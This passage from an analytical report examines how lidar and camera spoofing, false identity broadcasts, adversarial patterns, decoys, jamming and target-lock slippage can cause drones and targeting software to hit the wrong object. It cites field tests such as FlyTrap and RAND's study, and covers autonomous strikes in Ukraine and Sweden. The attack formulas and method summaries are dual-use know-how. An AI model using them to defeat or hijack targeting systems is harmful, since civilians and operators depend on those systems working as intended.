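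The team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle. Without interference it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at a speed the team had limited to 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, a spoofed wall made the vehicle stop for as long as the attack lasted. This second attack depended on the lidar being an older model with a predictable scan.

Lidar attacks can also make a real object appear to move. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) placed false points in line with a real vehicle from the camera's viewpoint. A single camera measures direction much better than distance, so the false points are consistent with its image, and the system's track of the vehicle can drift nearer or farther away. The team controlled the points reliably in simple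 physical tests but did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the spoofer and the target moving.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a laser attack on ground vehicles that find their position by matching lidar scans to a map. The attack shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres with each of three widely used matching methods. For targeting, this would have the same effect as a false GPS position.

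Electromagnetic interference can disturb a lidar's electronics without laser light. It needs less careful aiming than a laser, but its range is far shorter. In the *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) tests, it hid an object in over 80% of cases, with the attacker within four metres of the lidar and the vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h.

Few weapons depend on lidar as heavily as self-driving cars do, but many targeting systems use a laser rangefinder, which also works by timing a pulse. A false return would put the target's coordinates too near or too far along the line of sight. Producing one in the field would be difficult, because a rangefinder accepts light from only a narrow direction and measures briefly, often from kilometres away. The device that Sato and colleagues built also relied on a flat road and a lidar at a known height because it aimed only from side to side, so it could not follow a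 drone that changes height.

### Cameras

A camera records a scene accurately only if it stays steady during the exposure and the light reaching it comes from the scene. Glare from a lamp or laser washes out part of the image, hiding the objects there. Infrared light can do the same without people noticing, because many camera chips detect wavelengths that the eye cannot see. A projector can make a camera record an object that is not there by casting the object's image onto a road or wall.

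Projected light can also distort a drone's estimate of its own movement. Many small drones have a downward-facing camera that measures how the ground moves past. According to a 2025 review by Zhang and colleagues of attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, projected light can create false stationary features on the ground. The drone then drifts while its software registers no movement, especially indoors or at low altitude.

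Sound can break the second condition. A stabilised camera uses a gyroscope to sense shaking and moves the lens or the image to compensate. If sound disturbs the gyroscope, the stabiliser corrects for shaking that never happened and blurs the picture. If each pixel of a zoomed camera covers 0.1 milliradians, a six-metre vehicle 3,000 metres away is 20 pixels long, and a false correction of one milliradian during the exposure smears it by 10 pixels, half its length. The detector may miss the vehicle or draw the box around it in the wrong place.

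Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that combines sound with an adversarial pattern. The pattern has no effect until sound blurs the image, so the attacker can choose when the detector fails. Checking the software's performance beforehand would probably not reveal the problem.

Attacks on cameras depend heavily on lighting and aim. They also tend to weaken at close range, where an object fills more pixels and shows more detail. An object seen by a military drone from several kilometres away fills fewer pixels, which helps the attacker, but keeping a beam on a small, distant drone is difficult. Many cheap military drones use ordinary commercial cameras, so civilian results probably apply better to these cameras than to specialised sensors.

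For decades, aircraft have carried flares, and later lamps and lasers, to mislead heat-seeking missiles. But older heat-seekers follow a bright source without recognising its shape, so this experience gives little idea of how often projected light would deceive a modern image classifier.

### Motion sensors

The accelerometers and gyroscopes in phones and small drones contain tiny masses on springs. When the device accelerates or turns, the masses shift, and the electronics convert the shift into a reading. Sound near a mass's natural frequency can also move it by making it resonate, which produces a false reading of acceleration or rotation.

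Even a short disturbance can have a lasting effect on inertial navigation. A false acceleration of 0.1 m/s² for ten seconds adds five metres of position error and leaves a speed error of one metre per second. Without a correction, that speed error adds another 60 metres over the next minute. A drone that calculates a target's location from its own position will then report the target in the wrong place. A stronger disturbance can upset the drone's balance and crash it.

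Using sound to disrupt motion sensors is very difficult in practice. The sound source usually has to be close and well aimed, and background noise, the sensor's mounting and any shielding all affect the result. Some flight controllers carry several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone should not disturb all of them equally. Zhang and colleagues mention high-power laser pulses that set off vibrations in a gyroscope, but nobody has done this outside a laboratory. Larger missiles and aircraft often use gyroscopes that measure rotation with light instead of a vibrating mass, and these should be much less sensitive to sound.

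### How a brief error spoils a track

Tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, so hiding an object in one image seldom matters. The attacker has to sustain the error long enough to affect the track, which is much harder. Once the track is affected, though, the tracker can make the error worse.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors while running standard detection, tracking and prediction software on recordings of real traffic. In one case, they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the car as a new object and discarded its original track, losing its history. In another, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the software missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. In a third, an error of less than a metre in the observing vehicle's own position led the software to predict that another vehicle would accelerate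 towards it. These single cases show that such failures are possible, but not how often they would occur.

For a weapon, the lost history may matter more than the wrong label. If a drone had watched the vehicle pick up children at a school, the new track would not show the pickup, even after the software had corrected the label.

Researchers have been better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how often an enemy could exploit them. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies on road vehicles and found that 41 manipulated the input to a sensor. Most of the studies used simulations or recorded data, and most lidar and radar attacks assumed detailed knowledge of the victim's system. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combined several sensors.

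That assumption about the attacker's knowledge is probably more realistic in war than on the road. An army can take apart a captured drone and spend months studying its sensors. But it then has to use what it learns over longer distances, against equipment the other side may already have changed.

### False identity broadcasts

Ships and aircraft also broadcast their identity and position. Large ships use AIS (the automatic identification system), and airliners use ADS-B. In the United States, small drones broadcast similar information through Remote ID, which Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) call "highly unsecured" in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*.

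The receiver of these broadcasts reads the sender's position from the message instead of measuring it, and ordinary AIS and ADS-B messages carry no proof of who sent them. A ship can disappear from AIS tracking by switching off its transmitter, and false messages can make a nonexistent ship appear or show a real one in the wrong place. In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both in port at Odesa. A ship can also unknowingly broadcast a false position if its GPS is being spoofed.

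False broadcasts can cause targeting errors when software matches them to objects a radar has detected. If a false message places a warship near a port, the software may attach the warship's identity to a trawler there. The trawler then becomes a target by mistake, even though the radar measurement is accurate. The opposite error occurs when an enemy drone broadcasts an airliner's identity and the software treats the drone as civilian.

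Military identification friend or foe (IFF) systems are harder to spoof than civil broadcasts because modern versions encrypt the query and the reply. Civilian craft do not have the keys, so they identify themselves with broadcasts that can be faked. A force cannot rely on these broadcasts, but ignoring them could lead it to attack a real airliner. One cautious approach is to delay an attack on a target that broadcasts a civilian identity until another sensor has checked that identity, and never to attack because of a hostile identity in a broadcast without independent evidence.

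## Can paint, patterns and decoys make a classifier name the wrong object?

Software can misread a scene even when the camera records it accurately. An adversary can cause this by changing an object or the ground around it, without interfering with the sensor. Armies have long used paint, nets and dummies in this way, mainly to deceive people. Adversarial patterns are a newer method, and they can make a classifier fail even when a person looking at the same picture would see a car with a patterned poster on its roof.

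### Why small changes can add up

If each pixel counts as one dimension, every possible image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The images that a classifier scores equally as "truck" and "launcher" form a decision boundary in that space, and an attacker changes the label by moving an image across it. The standard formulation looks for the most harmful change of a limited size:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

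Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct class, *f* the classifier and δ the change to the image. The loss *L* rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, and ε is the most that any one pixel may change.

Suppose a classifier scores a 10,000-pixel picture of a truck, and "truck" leads "launcher" by 5 points. A barely visible change to one pixel moves that lead by 0.0005 points, up or down depending on the pixel. If an attacker changes every pixel in the harmful direction, the effects add up to 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5 points, erasing the lead. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically total √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05 points, a hundredth as much. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still fail against changes chosen by an attacker. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but they behave roughly like one for small changes to a given image, and anyone with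 a copy of the network can calculate the harmful direction for each pixel.

### What a pattern has to survive outdoors

An attacker on the ground cannot adjust every pixel in a drone's picture. A printed pattern affects only the pixels it covers, though it can change those as much as the ink allows. It also has to work in many different pictures, so researchers maximise the average loss over a range of viewing conditions:

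maximise, over *P*, the average over *t* of L(f(t(x, P)), y)

*P* is the pattern, and *t* is one combination of distance, angle, light and so on. This method is called expectation over transformation, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) credits it with making patterns robust to changing physical conditions. But a pattern that must work in every condition will usually be weaker in each of them than one made for that condition alone.

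Distance is probably the hardest condition to meet. If each pixel of a zoomed camera covers 0.1 milliradians, a poster 1.2 metres long spans 200 pixels from 60 metres away. From 3,000 metres it spans four, too few to carry a detailed pattern. The viewing angle changes the pattern's apparent shape, and sun or shade changes its colours. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a computer might choose, and fine detail blurs, so designers restrict patterns to printable colours and fairly gradual changes between them.

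An attacker who doesn't have the classifier can train a substitute, compute a pattern against that and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real one. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, measured how much this weakens the attack. Their small network classified 73% of a standard set of tiny photographs correctly. An attacker with a full copy of the network could cut that to 8%, and one with neither the network's design nor its training data could cut it to 18%.

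This was the easiest possible setting for an attacker, who could alter every pixel digitally and had training pictures very similar to the other side's. Printed patterns have often worked poorly on models other than the one they were made for. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which patterns made for YOLOv2, a popular object detector, worked poorly on its successor, YOLOv3.

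### Patterns seen from above

Du and colleagues carried out one of the first outdoor tests on overhead imagery. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained to find cars from above. The detector gives each possible object a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that something is there. The team computed patterns that lower this score, printed them and put them on car roofs or in strips on the ground around the cars. They then filmed the cars from a building 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. The table gives the average score with the pattern as a share of the score without it.

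| Car and position of pattern | Street, parked in sun | Street, parked in shade | Street, moving | Car park, parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, roof | 25% | 26% | 34% | 51% (sun) |
| White, roof | 29% | 20% | 29% | 75% (sun) |
| Blue, roof | – | – | – | 21% (shade) |
| Grey, ground | 43% | – | – | – |
| White, ground | 75% | – | – | – |

A lower score does not always hide the car. Most cars scored about 0.9 without a pattern, and the team counted any score of 0.5 or more as a detection. A car that kept 75% of its score would still be detected, at about 0.68, while one that kept 25% would fall far below the threshold. By this rough estimate, the average score fell below the threshold in nine of the eleven combinations.

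The conditions favoured the attacker, because the team had the detector itself and computed each pattern from pictures of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. The outdoor test also compared cars with a computed pattern only to cars with nothing on them. It did not include a meaningless pattern of the same size, so it cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering much of the roof.

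Digital tests suggest that much of a roof pattern's effect comes from covering the roof. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patterns into pictures of the same street. They measured mean average precision, a combined score for finding objects and drawing the boxes correctly. The score was 56% on clean pictures, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with a computed one, so the random pattern produced about 72% of the whole drop. For strips on the ground, the random pattern's share was about 59%.

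Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed design. Their other measure, the fall in the detector's confidence, supports this better than these figures do. Their conclusion that simulated weather did not help when designing patterns also depends on the measure. Patterns designed with it lowered confidence less but gave lower precision in every comparison. Woo and Lee's outdoor figures are identical to those of Du and colleagues, so they are not a second field test.

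Protecting parked aircraft is an obvious military use for these patterns, since a bomber is hard to hide under a net. In 2020 a team led by Richard den Hollander proposed laying patterns on such large objects, but Du and colleagues note that the team tested the idea only digitally. *CBA* (2023) instead puts the pattern on the ground around an aircraft and tests it on scaled-down scenes. A model aircraft on a patterned sheet is a fair test of the geometry, but it leaves out haze, dirt and the work of keeping a pattern many metres wide intact on an airfield.

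### Infrared and radar images

A pattern printed to fool an ordinary camera should do little to a thermal one, which records heat and is mostly unaffected by colour. The attacker has to change the pattern of heat instead. In 2021 a team led by Xiaopei Zhu did this with small light bulbs on a board. When a person held the board, a pedestrian detector's average precision fell by about 34%, compared with about 15% for a blank board of the same size. The test used people at fairly short range, and a vehicle with a hot engine would be harder to disguise this way.

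Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along the path of a moving aircraft or satellite. Neural networks have classified military vehicles in the main public dataset of these images with over 99% accuracy, though each image is cropped and centred on a single vehicle. Researchers have made these networks misidentify vehicles, but according to the RAND team, they had done so only by altering the image files.

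The RAND team also simulated corner reflectors, which an army could place on the ground. These cheap metal shapes return a strong echo and show up as bright spots. A reflector about 30 centimetres wide in the middle of each vehicle cut mean average precision from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect. Retraining the software on pictures that included reflectors restored precision to 56%. Such retraining depends on the defender knowing about the reflectors, but a cluster of bright spots is conspicuous and may well prompt a closer look.

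### FlyTrap

The most complete test of a printed pattern so far concerns tracking. Many consumer drones can follow a person by camera. The user marks the person, and the software draws a box around them in each new image. The drone judges distance from the size of the box, so it flies forward when the box shrinks and backs off when it grows. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this with a pattern printed on an umbrella. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the box shrinks to a small part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer as if the person were walking away.

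Simple geometry gives the distance at which the drone stops. An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, and the drone advances until the box is as large as it was at the start:

d = λ · r · d₀

Here *d₀* is the starting distance, λ is the umbrella's size divided by the person's height, and *r* is the box's size divided by the umbrella's size. If the drone starts at 12 metres, the umbrella is two-thirds of the person's height and the box is half the umbrella's size, the drone stops at 12 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 4 metres. The drone comes closer than that only if *r* keeps falling during the approach, so the team designed some patterns with detail that takes effect only as the camera gets nearer.

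The first tests used recorded video and four tracking networks that the team had full access to. An attack counted as a success if the tracker's box shrank below a set size, stayed inside the umbrella and kept a high enough confidence score. The success rate, averaged over many thresholds, was 54% for the approach patterns and 36% for a photograph of the person printed on the umbrella. With a person and a place not used in the design process, the rates were 34% and 13%.

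The team then printed the umbrellas and built a drone that ran the same networks. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and moving towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size. The approach patterns brought the drone to within half a metre in every run, against both networks they were made for, and the other patterns never did. The paper also reports a 100% success rate for bringing the drone within 9 metres, roughly the range of a net gun, but this figure is less informative because some runs began less than 9 metres away.

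The team then tested the attack in real flights on three commercial drones whose software it did not have, with ten flights for each drone. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting at 12 metres, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, and it never crashed. The other two drones are lighter and follow at about two metres. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. With so few flights, a result of six in ten could reflect a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The team designed the attack for distances of only up to 20 metres, and in simulation it became much weaker once the umbrella pointed about 30 degrees away from the camera.

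Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones, and it happened to look like a small standing person, which makes it partly a decoy. The drones did not react to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, so hiding behind something was not enough. But the team did not test these drones with an ordinary picture of a person, so it is unclear how much the computed design contributed.

An attack drone is meant to fly at its target anyway, so for weapons the tests matter less for the approach itself than as evidence about target lock. They show that a printed surface can take over the box that the software follows, even on a product whose software the attacker has never seen. If someone then carried that surface away from the marked person, or fixed it to another vehicle, the lock might go with it, though Xie and colleagues did not test this.

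### How much would patterns matter in war?

The RAND team concluded that patterns for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Their main evidence is a field test in which they drove a Jeep with patterns attached through scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from up to 120 metres. They had full knowledge of the three detectors they tested. In digital tests, the patterns reduced detection to almost nothing. Outdoors, the patterns sometimes made the software detect the Jeep as two objects, and they stopped working above about 30 metres.

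This seems to conflict with the results from 40 and 60 metres described above. The results probably differ because Du and colleagues made their patterns for one place and one camera height, while the Jeep's size, angle and background in the picture kept changing. An enemy in the field would face conditions much more like the Jeep's. However, the RAND report gives only example images from the field test and no detection rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

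RAND argues that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to be legible from a distant aircraft, which rules out moving vehicles. This is persuasive for high-altitude surveillance, but small attack drones come much closer. If each pixel of a cheap wide-angle camera covers one milliradian, a 1.2-metre pattern spans four pixels at 300 metres and 20 at 60 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers those last 60 metres in three seconds, so the pattern would have little time to break an established lock. It might have more time against a drone that hovers while it searches.

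RAND also calculates that, at 30 frames per second, a pattern that fools the classifier in 99% of video frames would still leave one correct identification every 3.3 seconds. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. In practice, a slow-moving drone's camera records nearly the same view in each frame, so a pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next, and the gaps between correct identifications could be much longer.

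The evidence that simpler means often work better is weaker than it may appear. The RAND team tested this on voice recordings, using software that identified the speaker correctly 82% of the time. A computed disturbance lowered that to 70%, static to 56% and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. But the comparison was uneven, because the team had taken the computed disturbance from an attack on a different task, turning speech into text. The test also provides little evidence about paint and nets, since it used only voice recordings.

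By contrast, Chen, of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, argues in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* that patterns could break the kill chain at several steps. Chen simulated an air attack on an airfield in a commercial war game. Without patterns, the attackers found the target in one second and destroyed it within six minutes. With patterns on the target, they needed 358 seconds to find it, lost four aircraft and gave up. However, Chen did not test any actual pattern. The game multiplied the chance of recognising the target by a random number between 0.1 and 0.9. The result shows the value of staying unrecognised by any means, since a camouflage net that reduced recognition by the same amount would have had the same effect in the game.

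A stronger objection is that the attacker may know more than RAND assumes. Xie and colleagues point out that anyone can buy a drone of the same model and try to extract its tracking software. An army can do the same with a captured drone, and its engineers could then design attacks using a full copy of the software, which gave the best results in every experiment above. The defender can respond by changing the software. The RAND team estimated that an update would take hours, but the time needed to notice an attack depends on luck and on how often people check the results, and a pattern that hides an object produces no alert to check.

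Newer work partly supports each side. The commercial drone flights of 2025 count against the view that patterns need detailed inside knowledge, but all the other umbrellas in those flights failed, which fits RAND's point that success is hard to plan. The 2026 study of overhead images added only digital results and acknowledges that its detector is not recent. None of these experiments involved a military targeting system. For now, patterns look like a plausible threat to cheap camera-guided drones at close range and a weak one to surveillance from high altitude.

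### Nets, tyres and dummies

Ordinary camouflage requires no knowledge of the classifier. Paint breaks up an object's outline, a net also covers its shadow and straight edges, and some modern nets reduce its heat and radar echo. This hides features that a classifier or a human analyst may depend on to identify the object. A software update cannot restore an outline that the camera never recorded, but the side using the classifier can train it on pictures of partly hidden vehicles.

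Even crude clutter may sometimes stop a classifier from recognising an object. In 2023 satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. She gave no figures, but her remark is consistent with the digital tests above, in which random colours on a car's roof accounted for most of the effect.

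The best-known decoys of the war in Ukraine, wooden replicas of American rocket launchers, deceived people. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in August 2022 that the replicas had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones filmed the replicas and relayed their coordinates, and the missiles flew there. The number comes from the side that built the decoys, and nobody outside the Russian forces can say whether software helped identify the targets. A decoy good enough to deceive a trained observer would probably deceive most classifiers too, since both rely on its shape.

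Decoys can also defeat a check by a second sensor. In the earlier example of a district with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, two independent sensors raised the share of correct alerts to about 77%. If the district also contains 20 decoys, and each sensor flags a decoy as often as a real launcher (90% of the time), both sensors will flag on average about 16 decoys, 8 real launchers and 2 or 3 other vehicles. Only about 30% of the confirmed alerts are then correct. The decoys must resemble launchers on both sensors, which may mean adding a heater or metal reflectors to a wooden decoy.

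Decoys also have a weakness, according to the RAND study, because a defender who discovers them can use pictures of them to train the classifier. The study otherwise left decoys to later work, so its doubts about computed patterns do not apply to decoys.

### Hiding a target or creating one

In nearly all the experiments on overhead images, the aim was to hide an object. Hiding a vehicle only requires the attacker to push one score below a threshold. To make a school bus register as a launcher, a pattern would have to raise the "launcher" score above the threshold and above every other class's score, and keep it there while the drone moves. Far fewer images meet those conditions than the condition for hiding a vehicle. In the formula, the attacker minimises the loss for one chosen wrong class instead of maximising the loss for the right one.

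Paint, patterns and decoys can in principle make a classifier name the wrong object. The RAND report describes a well-known experiment in which a classifier labeled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle because of a special pattern on its surface. The experimenters controlled the whole surface of a small object and photographed it from nearby. None of the field tests above achieved a comparable result with a full-sized civilian vehicle seen from the air, so using a printed pattern to draw fire onto civilians remains undemonstrated.

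Hiding a launcher or planting a decoy can still indirectly draw fire onto civilians, as false sensor data can. A classifier can also name the wrong object when no enemy is trying to deceive it. In the Jeep tests, one of the three detectors, trained on satellite pictures of towns, often labelled the Jeep a building before anyone had attached a pattern to it.

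## What happens when the weapon loses contact with its operator?

In most drone strikes, a person still chooses the target and can overrule a mistaken classifier. This safeguard depends on a link that carries pictures to the operator and commands to the drone. As the link weakens, the operator has less information for judging the target. If the link fails, the drone does whatever its makers programmed for that case.

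### How a link fails

Jamming often degrades a link before cutting it. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the most data a radio channel can carry without errors is:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

*C* is the limit in bits per second, *B* is the width of the channel in hertz, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. A 5 MHz channel whose signal is 15 times stronger than the noise can carry at most 20 megabits per second. If a jammer makes the noise five times stronger, the limit falls to 10 megabits per second. Many digital video links respond by sending smaller or more heavily compressed pictures. Analogue video, which many cheap drones use, becomes grainy instead.

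An old rule of thumb from night-vision research gives a rough idea of what the operator loses when the image resolution drops. For an even chance of noticing an object, a person needs about two pixels across its narrower side. Recognising it as a lorry rather than a tank takes about eight, and identifying the type takes about 13. If a zoomed camera whose pixels each cover 0.1 milliradians films a lorry 2.5 metres wide from 1,500 metres away, the lorry is about 17 pixels wide, enough to identify its type. At half the resolution it is about eight pixels wide, and at a quarter it is about four, so the operator can still notice it but probably can't tell whether it is a lorry or a tank.

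As the picture's resolution falls, the operator may lose sight of the people beside the target lorry while still recognising the lorry itself. A person half a metre wide covers about three pixels at full resolution and fewer than two at half.

An operator may also mistake a frozen picture for a live one. To save capacity, digital video sends a complete picture from time to time and only the changes in between. If the changes don't arrive, the screen may keep showing the last picture or mix old and new parts. When the picture shows a parked lorry, the operator may not notice that it has frozen. During a two-second freeze, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres, and someone may walk up to the lorry. A visible warning that the picture has stopped is a simple precaution.

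Delay makes it harder to mark the right object. Suppose a picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, who reacts in 0.5 seconds, and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the drone. A lorry travelling at 36 km/h moves ten metres in that second, and the mark may land on the vehicle behind it. Software can avoid this by sending the picture's number back with the mark, so that the drone can apply the mark to the stored picture and find the same object in later ones. Delay also makes steering by hand difficult, because the pilot reacts to an old picture and tends to overcorrect.

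The drone's pictures and the operator's commands can fail separately, because a jammer interferes with receivers, and the drone and the operator each have their own. When the drone is near the target, a jammer is usually much closer to it than to the operator, so the commands often fail first. The operator may then watch the drone head for the wrong vehicle without being able to stop it.

Some links fail without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break that connection, according to UNIAN's summary of the report. He added that Ukrainian operators often lose the signal before impact, partly because of Russian jamming and partly because of the way many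 drones are built. The operator can therefore lose the picture just as the target becomes large enough to see clearly.

### How target lock works

Target lock is meant mainly for this last part of the flight. The operator draws a box around an object, and the software stores that part of the picture as a template. In each new picture, the software compares the template with patches near the object's predicted position. It moves the box to the best match, and the autopilot steers towards the box. More advanced systems use a neural network for the comparison.

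Bohdan Sas, president of the Ukrainian drone company Buntar Aerospace, says this final step is relatively easy to automate and that developers can use OpenCV, a free software library. He is probably right when the object is in clear view, but it is harder to be sure the box is still on the same object after the view has changed.

Because the object looks different as the drone approaches, the template has to change too. One textbook method blends part of each new patch into it:

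new template = (1 − α) · old template + α · latest patch

Here α is the share of the template that comes from the latest patch. If α is 0.05 and the camera takes 30 pictures per second, only about 21% of the original template remains after one second. This does no harm as long as the box stays on the lorry. But if smoke covers the lorry for that second, about 79% of the template comes from pictures of smoke, and the software may follow the edge of the cloud or the next dark shape that comes out of it. If α is 0.005, about 86% of the original template remains after the same second of smoke, but the template may adapt too slowly when the lorry turns.

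Software can stop updating the template when the match is poor. That helps with a sudden change, but if the smoke thickens gradually, each picture can still match the previous one well.

### How the lock slips

If a building hides a moving lorry, the software has to predict where it will reappear. The lorry could be anywhere within a circle of area:

π · (v·t)²

In this formula, *v* is the lorry's speed and *t* is the time since the software last detected it. At 36 km/h, the circle covers about 0.3 hectares after three seconds and about seven hectares after 15. If similar lorries are scattered at random, with an average of one for every ten hectares, the chance that the circle contains at least one of them rises from about 3% to about 51%. Roads limit where the lorry can go, but they also bring other lorries closer together.

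The software can mistake one vehicle for a similar one parked beside it, even when both are in full view. From 300 metres away, two lorries five metres apart are separated by about one degree in the camera's view. If a gust turns the camera by one degree between two pictures, the second lorry appears where the first one was. Gyroscopes can correct for this, but the software cannot tell the lorries apart by appearance if they are the same model. The danger to civilians is probably greatest where an army uses ordinary vans and pickup trucks.

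Changes of scale become a problem in the final approach. Each second, the object's size in the picture grows by a fraction equal to the drone's speed divided by its distance from the object. At 20 metres per second, that is about 7% per second from 300 metres away and 100% per second from 20 metres. If each pixel of a cheap wide-angle camera covers one milliradian, a six-metre lorry is 20 pixels long at 300 metres and 300 pixels long at 20 metres. The first template contains almost no detail, so many objects resemble it. Later the software may shrink the box to a door or wheel, which hardly matters, or let it slide onto a neighbouring vehicle when only a second remains to correct the error. The FlyTrap tests used printed umbrellas to exploit the tracking software's dependence on the size of the box.

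Target lock also preserves any mistake the operator made when placing the mark. Through the wide-angle camera, a lorry 2.5 metres wide covers about eight pixels from 300 metres away, so by the rule of thumb the operator can recognise it as a lorry but cannot identify the type. If the link fails at that point, the drone's camera later records a much clearer picture, but no one can see it.

### Target lock in Ukraine

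Ukrainian drones still rely mainly on human pilots, with neural networks helping to steer the last part of the flight, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine. Zhluktenko calls target lock "very useful" and says that every system now on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop to a significant extent.

Several Ukrainian companies sell versions of it. The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a module that fits different drones. F-Drones makes the LITAVR, a drone that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, identifies the target and guides itself to impact while the operator controls only its speed. These claims come from makers, users and the government that supports them, and UNIAN's article doesn't give figures for how often a lock stayed on the marked object. The ministry also claims that one company has automated 95%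 of an interceptor drone's attack cycle, but that figure measures how much of the work the software does, not how often the drone hits an aircraft or how often that aircraft is the right one.

The best-known operation involving such software was Spider's Web in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in lorries. Ukraine claims the attack hit 41 aircraft. It also says some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. The total does not separate these strikes from those pilots completed, so it does not measure how well the software worked.

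If the Ukrainian account is accurate, these drones recognised aircraft themselves rather than only following an object that a human had marked. This is easier at an air base, where nearly everything that looks like a bomber is one. But software that recognises only the shape could still attack an aircraft that had not flown for years.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (2026). His account is hard to reconcile with Zhluktenko's description unless such attacks were trials or rare exceptions.

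The same article describes a Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) dates the attack to 6 July. Ukrainian officials and investigators told the New York Times that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks would choose the exact point to hit. The drone had no antennas for remote control. It failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

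Strong physical evidence supports the investigators' account, because the computer's unencrypted memory contained terrain images and code listing the objects to attack. But the account does not show that the software misclassified anything. The drone hit the building on the way to its target, and without a link nobody could steer it away or call off the attack.

### The Swedish test

In January 2026, a drone ranked and attacked a target by itself at a winter demonstration in Sweden. The test was part of ALMA, a project led by the manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors to develop a cheap loitering munition, a drone that can search an area before attacking. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest,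 then flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took under 320 seconds.

People still set the mission's parameters, started the system and kept a pilot ready to take over. Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map drawn by humans. The test showed that the drone could finish without instructions, but not how it would behave under jamming, because a standby pilot needs a working link. In a separate demonstration, reported in June, Scaleout deliberately cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala, rather than to a drone. The computer kept analysing images and sent its stored results once the connection returned.

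In Scaleout's post *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an engineer describes the software in more detail. The post covers a flight at −18 °C near Karlskoga, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration. The drone looked for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. Its software estimated each vehicle's position, gave each vehicle a weighted score and selected the one with the highest score. If the drone lost sight of its target, it flew to the last known position and kept looking, then resumed the attack once a detection there exceeded a confidence threshold.

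Each of these steps could turn a misclassification into a larger error. A camera can estimate distance from an object's known size:

distance = real length / angle it covers

A six-metre lorry 600 metres away spans 10 milliradians. Software that misclassifies it as a 12-metre launcher will calculate a distance of 1,200 metres. Scaleout reports that averaging many pictures reduced position errors to one or two metres, but averaging cannot remove an error caused by the same misclassification in every picture. A drone that then lost sight of the lorry would fly to a point 600 metres beyond it and might find another vehicle there.

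Ranking targets can also lead the drone to choose a vehicle it has wrongly identified as valuable. Scaleout does not publish its formula, but suppose the score is a vehicle's importance multiplied by the software's confidence in its identification. A command vehicle with an importance of 5 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 4.5. If launchers have an importance of 10, a lorry misidentified as a launcher with a confidence of 0.5 scores 5 and becomes the target. According to the post, the drone can also switch targets during a mission if a higher-priority one appears. A commander who approved an attack on the command vehicle would therefore need a way to prevent the switch.

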